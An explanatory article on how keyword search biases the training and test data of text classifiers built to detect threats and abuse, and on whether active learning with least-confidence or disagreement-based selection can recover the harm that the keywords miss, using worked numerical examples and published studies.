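# Keyword-matching bias in training data for text classifiers, and active learning as a remedy

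## How keyword search and active learning are used to train a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into classes. An email service uses one to separate spam from ordinary mail, and a social media company may use one to find threats, hate speech or talk of self-harm among a very large number of harmless posts. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. When harmful text is rare, the people building the classifier often use a keyword search to find examples. These examples mostly contain the words the builders expected, so the classifier may miss harm that people phrase in other ways. Keyword-matching bias is the over-representation, in training or test data, of documents in the class that contain the searched words. In active learning, the partly trained classifier helps to choose which documents people label next. This can correct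 the bias or make it worse, depending on how the documents are chosen.

### From a document to a decision

The target class is the kind of text that the classifier should find, such as threats. A two-way classifier is a function p that takes a document x and returns p(x), the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that x belongs to the target class. The classifier flags the document if p(x) is above a threshold and passes it otherwise. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) sets the threshold at 0.5. Lowering it catches more of the target class but raises more false alarms.

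Logistic regression, the first method that Jurafsky and Martin explain, computes the probability from the document's features. Each feature, such as the presence of a particular word, has a weight. The classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds, adds a constant b, and converts the total z to a probability between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. Suppose that training on threats has given the word "kill" a weight of 5, left every other word at zero, and set b to −4. "I will kill you" then has z = 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the classifier flags it. "I could kill for a coffee" also gets 0.73, so the classifier flags it by mistake. "Watch your back on the way home" has z = −4 and a probability of 0.02, so the classifier does not flag it. Real classifiers use far more features, and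 many now build on a pretrained language model that takes account of context, but they too return a probability and learn the class from the labelled examples.

Builders test a classifier by comparing its decisions with human labels on documents they kept out of training. The invented counts below are for 10,000 such documents, of which 100 belong to the target class.

| | In the target class | Not in the target class |
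|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,840 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the class, here 60 out of 120, or 50%. Recall is the share of the class that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

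Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 99% in this example, but a classifier that flagged nothing would also score 99%. Jurafsky and Martin give a similar example of a million tweets, 100 of which are about a certain company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is right 99.99% of the time but has a recall of zero.

### Why builders search for examples

Prevalence is the share of all documents that belong to the target class. The simplest way to collect training examples is to label documents drawn at random. This works well at a prevalence of 50% but is very wasteful at 1%. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, point out that at 1% prevalence, 1,000 random labels would yield around ten examples of the target class. Collecting 500 examples would take about 50,000 labels. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential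 Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered a class that makes up one document in 1,000, which they thought quite typical. A random sample of 500 documents has about a 61% chance of containing no member of such a class.

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners of natural language processing between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 138 respondents who had at some point lacked labelled data, 94% agreed that the shortage was still a limiting factor in general. Only 30% thought that synthetic training data from generative AI was a workable solution for their own tasks. The respondents were mostly academics, and Europe was over-represented. The tools have also improved a good deal since the survey, so the figures may be out of date, especially the second.

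The usual shortcut is to search the collection for trigger words, which are words or phrases that the builder expects documents in the target class to contain. People then read the matched documents, those that contain at least one trigger word. Some belong to the target class and others, such as "I could kill for a coffee", do not. The classifier trains on both. Nobody reads the unmatched documents, which contain no trigger word, unless the builder adds some another way.

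This shortcut is common in research on abusive language. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 73 used keywords or hashtags to select documents, more than used any other method. They also found that 26 drew on pages that attract abuse, 25 drew on users known for posting it, and 47 combined several methods. When keyword search is combined with other methods, text without a listed keyword is still excluded if documents must satisfy every condition, but some of it can enter if one condition is enough.

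Two recent projects evidently considered a word list alone too narrow. For *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, researchers took terms from published hate speech lexicons, had native speakers revise the lists, and crowdsourced more keywords. For *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish videos, researchers searched YouTube with 56 terms from a government guide to inclusive language and 29 from Hatebase, an online lexicon of offensive terms. They also chose channels and playlists by hand.

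Choosing keywords carefully does not solve the problem, because the builder may not know what a keyword leaves out. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be useful. They report that coverage using the phrase "birth control", which looks precise, leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives. A builder who knew this in advance could search for the missing coverage directly.

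### Explicit and implicit harm

A keyword search for harmful text is likely to miss implicit abuse. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) distinguished explicit abuse, whose potential to be abusive is unambiguous, from implicit abuse, which is obscured by sarcasm, ambiguous terms or a lack of profanity. They observed that particular keywords often indicate explicit abuse, but that a word list for implicit abuse may be impractical to build.

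For a keyword search, the line that matters is a little different. Explicit harm, in this narrower sense, is harm expressed with slurs, profanity or other trigger words, and implicit harm is harm expressed without them. If the list for insults contains "idiot" and the list for threats contains "hurt", the following invented messages fall on either side:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | "You are an idiot." | "I see you did your best. Next time, ask a grown-up." |
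| Threat | "I will hurt you if you come back." | "Nice bicycle. It would be a pity if the brakes failed." |

The same text can be classified differently under the broad and narrow senses. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" as an example of explicit abuse. The sentence is openly hostile but contains no slur or profanity, so a search for offensive words would miss it. The unmatched part of a target class therefore includes blunt statements in ordinary words that are not on the keyword list, as well as innuendo and coded language.

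*Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) argued that collecting texts by searching for known abusive words would not produce a representative sample of implicit abuse. It also noted that implicit abuse made up only a small proportion of many datasets at the time.

### The active-learning cycle

Active learning spreads the labelling over several rounds, using what the classifier has learned so far to choose which documents to label next. It needs a seed set of labelled documents to train the first classifier and a pool of unlabelled documents to choose from in later rounds.

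1. Label a seed set that contains some members of the target class.
2. Train a classifier on all the documents labelled so far.
3. Score the pool by computing p(x) for every document in it.
4. Use a selection rule to pick a batch of b documents from the pool.
5. Have people label the batch, and move it from the pool to the labelled set.
6. Go back to step 2 and retrain, until the labelling budget is spent; the last classifier trained is the final one.

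If L₀ is the seed set and Q₁ the first batch, the second classifier trains on L₁ = L₀ ∪ Q₁, and so on. A budget of B labels beyond the seed set allows B/b rounds. Silcock and Löwe, for example, started from 100 labelled documents and ran ten rounds of 100, so their final classifiers trained on 1,100. Random sampling fits the same scheme, with a selection rule that ignores p(x) and draws the batch at random.

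Some projects stop labelling for reasons other than money. In one set of analyses in *Improving Probabilistic Models In Text Classification Via Active Learning*, Bosley, Kuzushima and colleagues (2024) stopped labelling when another round changed the F1 score on held-out documents by less than 0.01. Romberg and colleagues examined 33 real annotation projects from 2020 or later and found that 39% stopped when the budget ran out and 30% stopped after an evaluation on held-out labelled data.

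Keyword search can be used again in step 1, to choose the seed set. Bosley and colleagues assumed a randomly drawn seed set, which is reasonable for the classes they tested, each of which made up at least 5% of the documents. If the target class made up only 1%, a random seed set of 100 documents would contain one member of it on average, and often none. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, noted that people sometimes use a keyword search here instead of random sampling, and Lewis and Gale had already suggested building the first classifier from words that the human teacher proposes. Active learning therefore reduces the number of labels needed after this step, but for a rare class it usually starts from the same kind of word list whose bias it might be expected to correct.

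If the builder fills the pool only with keyword search results, no selection rule can pick a document that didn't match the keywords.

### Least-confidence selection

The best-known selection rule, and the dominant one in the 33 projects that Romberg and colleagues examined, picks the documents about which the classifier is least sure. In its general form it looks at the probability of each document's most likely class and takes the documents for which that probability is lowest. With two classes, the probability of the more likely one is the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x), which equals 0.5 + |p(x) − 0.5|. The rule therefore reduces to choosing

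x* = argmin |p(x) − 0.5|, over all documents x in the pool,

or, for a batch, the b documents with the smallest values of |p(x) − 0.5|. If four documents in the pool have probabilities of 0.02, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.97, their distances from 0.5 are 0.48, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.47. A batch of two would consist of the documents at 0.45 and 0.60. The reasoning is that a label teaches the classifier most where it is undecided, while a label for the document at 0.97 would probably just confirm what it already predicts.

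In 1994, Lewis and Gale introduced uncertainty sampling for text classifiers. This method, also called least-confidence selection, chooses the texts the classifier is least sure about for labeling. They took half of each batch from texts with predicted probabilities just above 0.5 and half from those just below, partly to limit exact duplicates.

Lewis and Gale tested their selection rule on the titles of Associated Press news items, with 319,463 titles available for training and ten categories whose prevalence ranged from 0.07% to 0.49%. Each run began with three titles from the category and added four labels a round for 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labels. For stories about Burma, the resulting classifiers had a mean F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.20 when Lewis and Gale instead selected the titles most likely to belong to the category. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many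 labels to do as well. Training on the full set of titles gave an F1 of only 0.46 for Burma. Lewis and Gale suspected that this score was low because their method of choosing word features worked poorly with large training sets.

The result explains why the rule became popular, and it was strong evidence for its time about how much labeling the rule requires. It is weaker evidence about biased seed sets, because Lewis and Gale drew their three starting examples at random from the category. Some draws were still badly unrepresentative, and in those runs the rule took considerably longer to start finding further members. A seed set from a keyword search is always unrepresentative because it contains only documents that match the keywords. Least-confidence selection picks the documents scored closest to 0.5, so if the first classifier scores an implicit threat at 0.02, the rule may leave it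 in the pool round after round.

Silcock and Löwe set two requirements for active learning when the target class is rare. The final classifier should perform well overall, and the active learning cycle should find the parts of the class that the seed set did not cover. A part with no examples in the seed set is an omitted subgroup, and a classifier can reach a respectable F1 while missing a small one entirely. When the seed set comes from a list of trigger words, the second requirement means that the cycle should find the parts of the class that those words missed.

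## What keyword selection does to the training data, and why test scores hide it

Suppose a messaging service wants to find threats among 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. A keyword search returns 10,000 messages. People read all of them and find that 4,000 are harmful and 6,000 are not. The search has missed the other 6,000 harmful messages, though the builder doesn't know this.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
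|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Unmatched | 6,000 | 984,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the classifier trained on the search results finds 95% of matched threats and 10% of unmatched threats, its recall on matched messages kept out of training is 95%. Across the whole collection, it finds 3,800 of the 4,000 matched threats and 600 of the 6,000 unmatched ones, so its true recall is 4,400 out of 10,000, or 44%.

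More generally, let m be the share of the target class that contains a trigger word, and let R_M and R_U be the recall on matched and unmatched harm. The true recall is

R = m × R_M + (1 − m) × R_U.

A test on matched messages measures only R_M. With R_M at 95% and m at 40%, the true recall could range from 38% (if the classifier misses all the unmatched harm) to 98% (if it finds all of it). A larger test set from the same search would measure R_M more precisely but would not narrow this range. In practice, the builder doesn't know m either.

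Precision can mislead in the same way. If the classifier flags 5% of the matched harmless messages and 1% of the unmatched ones, its precision on matched messages is 3,800 out of 4,100, or 93%. Across the whole collection, 9,840 false alarms among unmatched messages lower its precision to 30%.

These figures are invented, and audits of published abuse datasets give a better idea of the real gap. A classifier's behavior on messages that contain none of the keywords also depends on where the builder gets the harmless examples, and the two common designs fail in different ways.

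### Harmless examples from the same search

The builder can train a classifier on the 10,000 matched messages, using the labels people gave them. Every training message then contains a trigger word, so the classifier cannot use the presence of one to separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

If a keyword list contains only the word "kill", every message used to train a logistic regression classifier contains that word. Each message's score then includes both the classifier's constant and the weight of "kill", so the training data determine only the sum of the two. A constant of −4 and a weight of 5 fit the data exactly as well as a constant of 1 and a weight of 0, but they give very different results for a message without "kill". If no other word in that message carries weight, its probability is 0.02 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Some detail of the training method, such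 as a preference for small weights, determines which values the classifier learns. With a longer list, the classifier can learn that one trigger word is a worse sign than another, but every training message still contains at least one of them.

This classifier learns to tell "I will kill you" from "I could kill for a coffee". Some of that may carry over to unmatched messages, for instance if it has learned to give weight to "you". But 40% of matched messages are harmful, compared with 0.6% of unmatched ones, so the odds of harm are about 109 times higher in the training data. If the classifier applied the training odds to unmatched messages, it would raise a very large number of false alarms. The builder would probably notice these soon after deployment, but a test on matched messages would not reveal them.

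### Harmless examples drawn at random

Alternatively, the builder can combine the 4,000 matched threats with 4,000 harmless messages that people have picked out of a random sample. Only 6,000 of the 990,000 harmless messages, or 0.6%, contain a trigger word, so about 24 of the 4,000 harmless examples would contain one. Trigger words alone would therefore almost perfectly separate the threats from the harmless messages in the training data. The table shows how well a classifier would do if it flagged every message with a trigger word and no others.

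| | On the training data | On the whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.4% | 40% |
| Recall | 100% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.997 | 0.40 |

A test set put together in the same way would give the same near-perfect scores as the training data.

Research on how neural networks learn suggests that the classifier may not learn the other words that threats have in common well. In logistic regression, each harmful example raises the weights of its words by an amount proportional to 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the predicted probability that the message is harmful. Once the trigger word alone has raised this probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and the other words in the message gain weight fifty times more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect gradient starvation. It analysed a class in which every example has one feature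 and only some have a second, which closely resembles the harmful half of this training set, and found that the first feature slows the learning of the second. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reported that, in a simple two-dimensional example, neither longer training nor a different optimisation method made the network use the neglected feature.

Frequency also matters after training has finished. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. When the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, the weight that the network gives to the direction of cluster k has size

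π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. If V and ‖μ_k‖ are both 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. A cluster with no training data, which is the position of unmatched harm here, gets zero. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in larger networks, but they tested them on images, so the formula is only a rough guide for text.

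*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) offers a more hopeful analysis, in which training on all the data at once favours misleading shortcuts, while training on small random batches, the usual practice, favours features that are strictly correct. It's unclear how much this would help here, since about nine in ten batches of 32 messages would contain no harmless message with a trigger word to contradict the shortcut.

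### How selection exaggerates the evidence in a word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out how biased collection makes a single word predictive. In their model, half of the examples that contain a certain word belong to the class. A person collecting data comes across examples at random. If an example contains the word but does not belong to the class, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among the collected examples that contain the word, the share that belongs to the class is then

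1 / (2 − r),

which rises from 50% when r is 0 to 100% when r is 1. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to 50%. It only makes the biased figure more precise, and a classifier that exploits it will score well on any test set with the same bias.

The same reasoning applies to a word that is real evidence of harm. If a share q of the messages with the word are harmful before selection, the share afterwards is q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r)). In the million-message example, q is 0.4. The random sample contains 24 of the 6,000 harmless messages with a trigger word, so r is 0.996. Selection therefore raises the harmful share of messages with a trigger word from 40% in the collection to 99.4% in the training data.

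Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because a competent reader would not decide on one word alone. That seems too strict for a harm filter. A message with a trigger word is far more likely to be harmful than one without, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to classify accurately can use such a correlation. Keyword selection is still a problem for a filter, because it exaggerates how strongly a trigger word indicates harm and removes the examples from which the classifier could learn other signs of it.

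A strong correlation in the training data also doesn't prove that a classifier relies on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) developed an automated test of reliance. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", and a statistical filter keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and the test measures how far the classifier's probability moves. They tried ten patterns on two classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine, and the one built on RoBERTa relied on six. They found no pattern that the classifier relied on in sentiment classification.

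Keyword selection produces much stronger correlations than most of these, where "never", for example, raised the odds of one label by a factor of 2.86. A classifier will very likely use a trigger word that almost separates the classes, but how much it relies on the word will vary with the model. A builder can check this by rewriting some matched threats without their trigger words and scoring them again.

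### Random documents that nobody has read

Reading thousands of random messages to confirm that about 99% are harmless can seem wasteful. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) describes a common first step of treating all unlabelled documents as if they were outside the class.

A random sample of 4,000 messages would contain about 40 harmful ones, 16 that match a keyword and 24 that don't. If the builder assumes that the whole sample is harmless, only 1% of its labels are wrong, but the training data would contain 24 unmatched threats labeled harmless and none labeled harmful. A larger random sample would only add more of these mislabeled threats. If the test set is labeled under the same assumption, each unmatched threat that the classifier correctly flags would count as a false alarm.

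A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let s = 1 if a message carries the label "harmful" in the training data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, defines the propensity score e(x) as the probability that a document gets this label, given its features and given that it does belong to the class. If the builder trains on the whole collection and assumes that every unmatched message is harmless, the classifier estimates

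Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) × Pr(harmful | x).

If e(x) is the same number c for every harmful message, dividing by c recovers the probability of harm. But e(x) often varies. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that people may label certain examples because they are easier to obtain or more obviously members of the class. A builder who knows e(x) can still correct for that. After a keyword search, however, e(x) is 1 for matched messages and 0 for unmatched ones. The product is then zero for every unmatched message, however threatening, so the probability of harm can't be recovered by dividing by e(x).

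### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

The standard correction for a biased sample is to weight each example by one divided by its probability of selection. If people had labelled a random 1% of the unmatched messages, they would have read 9,900 and found about 60 threats. With a weight of 100 each, those 60 would stand for all 6,000. The result would be unbiased but noisy, because so much would depend on 60 messages.

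Keyword selection gives messages without a keyword no chance of entering the training data. Weighting examples by the inverse of their chance of selection cannot correct this, because there are no such examples to weight and the inverse of zero is undefined. Giving some threats that contain a keyword more weight than others only changes the mix of harmful messages within that group.

*A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (Carlson and Dell, 2025) states a general requirement, called overlap, for correcting estimates that rest on AI predictions. Every document in the population of interest must have a probability of being checked above some positive minimum. Carlson and Dell observe that social scientists often break this rule by checking only documents with certain keywords and then drawing conclusions about all documents. The checked documents contain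 no information about the classifier's errors on the rest. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) add that a language model's errors plausibly depend on the terms in a text, so its performance on texts with the keywords may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

Methods that balance the training data run into the same difficulty. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce a classifier's reliance on a pattern by grouping the training examples by label and by whether they contain the pattern, then sampling equally from each group. A trigger word gives four groups, but after a keyword search, the group of harmful messages without a trigger word is empty and can't be sampled.

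The classifier might still detect unmatched harm. If it is built on a pretrained language model, it might recognise "Watch your back on the way home" as a threat even though its training examples all contain "kill". R_U could then be well above the 10% assumed here, but the builder would need labelled messages from outside the search to find out.

### A keyword filter that stays in place

The builder may also keep the keyword search running after training and apply the classifier only to the messages that match. This saves compute, since the classifier scores 10,000 messages instead of 1,000,000, and it avoids false alarms among unmatched messages. But the system's recall can't exceed m, which is 40% in the example. A classifier with 95% recall on matched harm finds 3,800 of the 10,000 threats, and a perfect one would find only 200 more. The test score of 95% is correct for the classifier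 on matched messages, but the recall of the whole system is only 38%.

The same classifier reaches 44% without the filter. The builder can raise the ceiling only by adding keywords that match more of the harmful content.

Keyword filters of this kind are very common in social science. Wankmüller (2022), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*, gives 17 examples of studies that used keywords to select texts, with lists of 1 to 218 words. She considers low recall at this step worse than low precision, because researchers can remove irrelevant documents later but will never see the relevant ones the search missed. She also cites research that found that different people's keyword lists for the same subject tend to have little in common, so the ceiling on recall may depend a good deal on who wrote the list.

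### Deleting the trigger words

The simplest way to stop a classifier from relying too much on trigger words is to delete them from the training text. "I will kill you" becomes "I will you", and the classifier has to learn from the remaining words. This helps mainly when the harmless examples come from a random sample, because the trigger words then reveal which examples are harmful.

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, tested deletion in weakly supervised classification, where a rule assigns the training labels and nobody reads the documents. Each class had a list of trigger words, called seed words, and a document received the label of the class whose seed words it contained. The rule mislabeled a post about a car's power windows as computers, for example, because "windows" was on the computer list. Across the six datasets, between 11% and 32% of the labels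 were wrong.

To decide which labels to keep, Dong and colleagues deleted the trigger words of the assigned class from each matched document and trained a BERT classifier on the remaining text. They kept the half of the labels that this classifier was most confident in. They then trained a new classifier on that half, used it to label more documents, added its most confident predictions to the training set, and repeated this for five rounds. The table gives micro-F1 scores in percent, averaged over five runs. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes before computing F1.

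| Dataset | All labels kept | Best half, trigger words left in | Best half, trigger words deleted | Best half, random words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83.9 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 80.5 | 78.9 | 86.4 | 84.4 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 87.8 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 68.2 | 64.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 73.0 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 |
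| Rotten Tomatoes | 71.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 73.6 |

The second and third columns of scores give the fairest comparison, because they differ only in the deletion. The deletion raised scores on all five topic datasets, in one case by 36 points. A further experiment supports the idea that the trigger words caused the problem. When Dong and colleagues introduced the same number of wrong labels at random, the classifier's confidence remained a good guide to which labels were right, but it became unreliable when the wrong labels were associated with particular words.

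The last column is for builders who no longer have the keyword list. If each word is deleted with probability p, the chance of removing all n_s trigger words while keeping at least one of n_c other informative words is p^n_s × (1 − p^n_c). A typical AG News document has one trigger word and 27 other informative words. For such documents, the best p is about 0.88, which achieves this in 85% of them. *MASKER* (2020) had earlier tried a related approach, hiding the keywords during training and making the model reconstruct them from the surrounding text.

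These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easier than finding threats. A news story about sport usually contains many words about sport, so plenty of evidence remains after the deletion. A threat detector's harmless class also has no keyword list. Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film review extracts sorted by sentiment, is probably the closest of the six to short abusive messages, and deletion made no clear difference there.

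A builder who tests deletion only on matched messages could also discard a better classifier. If deletion lowered recall on matched harm from 95% to 90% and raised it on unmatched harm from 10% to 30%, true recall would rise from 44% to 54%, but the test would show only the drop from 95% to 90%.

Deleting keywords from the training documents does not add examples of harmful text that contains no keywords. Removing "hurt" from "I will hurt you if you come back" does not produce a veiled threat such as "Nice bicycle. It would be a pity if the brakes failed." In later rounds, Dong and colleagues added documents that matched no keywords, but the classifier itself chose and labelled them. If it classifies a veiled threat as harmless with high confidence, the threat may enter the training set with that label.

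## When low-confidence selection finds what the keywords missed, and when it does not

A classifier can learn about unmatched harm only from correctly labelled examples of it, so people have to read some unmatched messages. In the million-message example, someone who read them at random would find one threat in every 165. Active learning can reduce the amount of reading, but only for some kinds of threat.

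### Searching only the unmatched messages

The procedure is the ordinary active-learning cycle with a smaller pool.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled search results, together with harmless messages from a random sample.
2. Remove every message that contains a trigger word from the pool.
3. Run the rest of the cycle on what remains, using least-confidence selection, and add every message that people label to the training set, including the harmless ones.

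Without the random harmless messages in step 1, the training data doesn't determine how the classifier scores unmatched messages. Step 2 makes no difference if people have already read all the matched messages. On a large platform, though, a keyword search may return far more messages than people can read, and without step 2 the unread matches would compete with unmatched messages for labels.

"Low confidence" can mean that the classifier's prediction is uncertain, with a probability of harm near 0.5, or that the probability of harm is low. The procedure uses the first meaning. A builder who used the second would pick messages scored at 0.02 or 0.12 rather than at 0.45 or 0.60. The classifier is usually right that such low-scoring messages are harmless, so picking them would probably find fewer threats than random sampling.

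Unmatched messages have no trigger word to raise their scores, so few score above 0.5 at the start. The messages closest to 0.5 are then mostly the highest-scoring ones in the pool, so the first rounds are effectively a search for the most likely remaining threats.

### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression classifier has learned a constant of −2, a weight of 4 for the trigger word "kill", and a weight of 1 for each of three context words, "alone", "tonight" and "family", which often appeared in the matched threats. After one round of labelling and retraining, the weight for "kill" falls to 3, the weight for each context word rises to 1.5, and a new word, "watching", gets a weight of 1. The constant stays at −2.

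| Message | Truth | First score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will kill you tonight." | Threat | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| "You're alone tonight and I'm watching." | Threat | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| "Home alone tonight, bring soup!" | Harmless | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "I'm watching your family." | Threat | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| "I'm still watching." | Threat | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| "Nice bicycle. It would be a pity if the brakes failed." | Threat | 0.12 | 0.12 |
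| "The train is late again." | Harmless | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first batch contains the two messages that score exactly 0.50, each with two context words and no trigger word. People label one of them as a threat, and the classifier learns from it to associate "watching" with threats. It then flags "I'm watching your family", which it had scored at 0.27 and let through. "I'm still watching" stays below the threshold but moves closer to 0.5, so a later batch may include it. The retrained classifier also wrongly flags the invitation to bring soup. In practice, training on the harmless label would probably give "soup" a negative weight and correct this.

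The threat about the bicycle shares no words with any labelled message, and its score does not change. Every other message without a known word, including the remark about the train, has the same score. The rule will never select the threat as long as the pool holds enough messages with scores closer to 0.5.

An intermediate message could raise the bicycle threat's score. "It would be a pity if someone found you alone tonight" contains two context words and would score 0.50 in the first round. If training on its label gave "pity" a weight of 1, the bicycle threat would rise to 0.27. Low-confidence selection can therefore find an omitted kind of threat only if that kind shares features with labelled messages, directly or through a chain of intermediate messages, and each message in the chain scores close enough to 0.5 to enter a batch.

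In a classifier built on a pretrained language model, the shared features need not be words. The model may represent "pity" and "shame" similarly, which should shorten the chains. But Silcock and Löwe found that such a classifier, trained with least-confidence selection, still recognised only 2% of the omitted subgroups in a hate speech dataset.

An older experiment tried nearly the opposite restriction. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, ran 200 rounds of active learning on each of 43 categories of Reuters news. After 50 ordinary rounds, they limited the pool to documents containing at least one of ten terms that were unusually common in the labelled set, and updated the terms every round. Recall was on average 5.1% higher than with ordinary active learning, with no significant loss of precision. In the category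 GVIO, recall rose from 54% to about 69%, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the labels.

These terms came from the labelled documents, so they work like the context words in the example. A builder could combine the two restrictions and look for unmatched messages that contain learned terms. That should find more threats per label, but it would exclude the bicycle threat. Velipasaoglu and colleagues saw no improvement for their small categories.

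### Missed clusters

The bicycle threat is an example of the missed cluster effect, in which active learning overlooks a whole group of similar documents because the classifier is confidently wrong about them. *Performance Thresholding in Practical Text Classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) described this effect for text. About a third of the relevant Reuters documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds. The paper gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes the bias, but it also described situations in which active learning succeeds despite it.

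Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning* (2011), uses a simple example to show that more labels may not help. The data lie in four groups along a line, and the classifier is a threshold that puts everything to its right in the target class. The table compares the threshold that active learning settles on with the best possible one.

| Group, from left to right | Share of data | In the target class? | Threshold found | Best threshold |
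|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | No | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 5% | Yes | All wrong | Correct |
| 3 | 5% | Right half only | Correct | Left half wrong |
| 4 | 45% | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

A small random seed set is likely to come entirely from groups 1 and 4, which hold 90% of the data. The first threshold then falls between them, in group 3, and every point the learner later selects for labeling also comes from group 3. It learns group 3 perfectly but never selects any points from group 2, which it confidently classifies as outside the class. As Dasgupta notes, it would not find the best threshold even with infinitely many labels.

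With random seeds, a larger seed set would solve this. Ten random points have a 60% chance of missing group 2, and 100 have only a 0.6% chance. If the seeds come from a keyword search that cannot match group 2, the seed set will miss it no matter how large it is.

Silcock and Löwe cite 2011 work by Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost, who observed missed clusters inside a rare target class and warned that overall scores hide them. In Dasgupta's example, the classifier labels 95% of the data correctly but mislabels all of group 2.

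Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, studied a related case, in which the learner misses an entire class. The task was to mark names of people and cancers in a mix of news and biomedical sentences. Cancer terms were over nine times as common as names of people, and the two never appeared in the same sentence. When the seed set contained neither, the learner selected mainly cancer terms and missed the names of people until more than 4,000 words had been labelled if it selected single words, or almost 30,000 if it selected whole sentences. It then happened to misclassify some people's names as cancer terms with low confidence, and so selected them for labelling. Once it had their labels, its performance on people rose steeply.

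Accidents of this kind are more likely when the classes resemble each other or occur together. In a real biomedical collection, 26% of the sentences that mentioned the more common class also mentioned the rarer one. Selecting whole sentences largely avoided the problem, because people labelled the rarer names along with the uncertain ones. A builder looking for threats might benefit similarly from having people label whole conversations, since an unmatched threat may well come just before or after a matched one. Step 2 would then have to remove single messages rather than every conversation containing a trigger word.

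### Asking where classifiers disagree

The learner in Dasgupta's example misses group 2 partly because it uses only one classifier. He describes a method that keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far and selects an example for labelling whenever any two of them disagree on it. Thresholds anywhere between groups 1 and 4 fit the first labels, so the classifiers disagree on group 2 and it gets labelled.

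Two classifiers can fit the messages that match the keyword "kill" equally well but give a message without the word scores of 0.02 and 0.73. A rule based on disagreement would select that message for labeling. Least-confidence selection would pass over it if training had happened to produce the classifier that scores it 0.02.

The difficulty is the number of labels. If some classifier in the family makes no mistakes, the method reaches an error below ε with roughly

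θ × d × log(1/ε)

labels, compared with about d/ε for random sampling. Here d measures how flexible the family is, and θ measures how large the disputed region remains as the surviving classifiers come to agree. For thresholds on a line, θ is only 2. For linear classifiers on smoothly distributed data, θ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and so does d. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, their product could exceed the number of messages in the example many times over. This is an upper bound, so a real project might need far fewer labels, but Dasgupta also reports that practical versions of the method tend to ask for far too many.

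### Sampling from clusters

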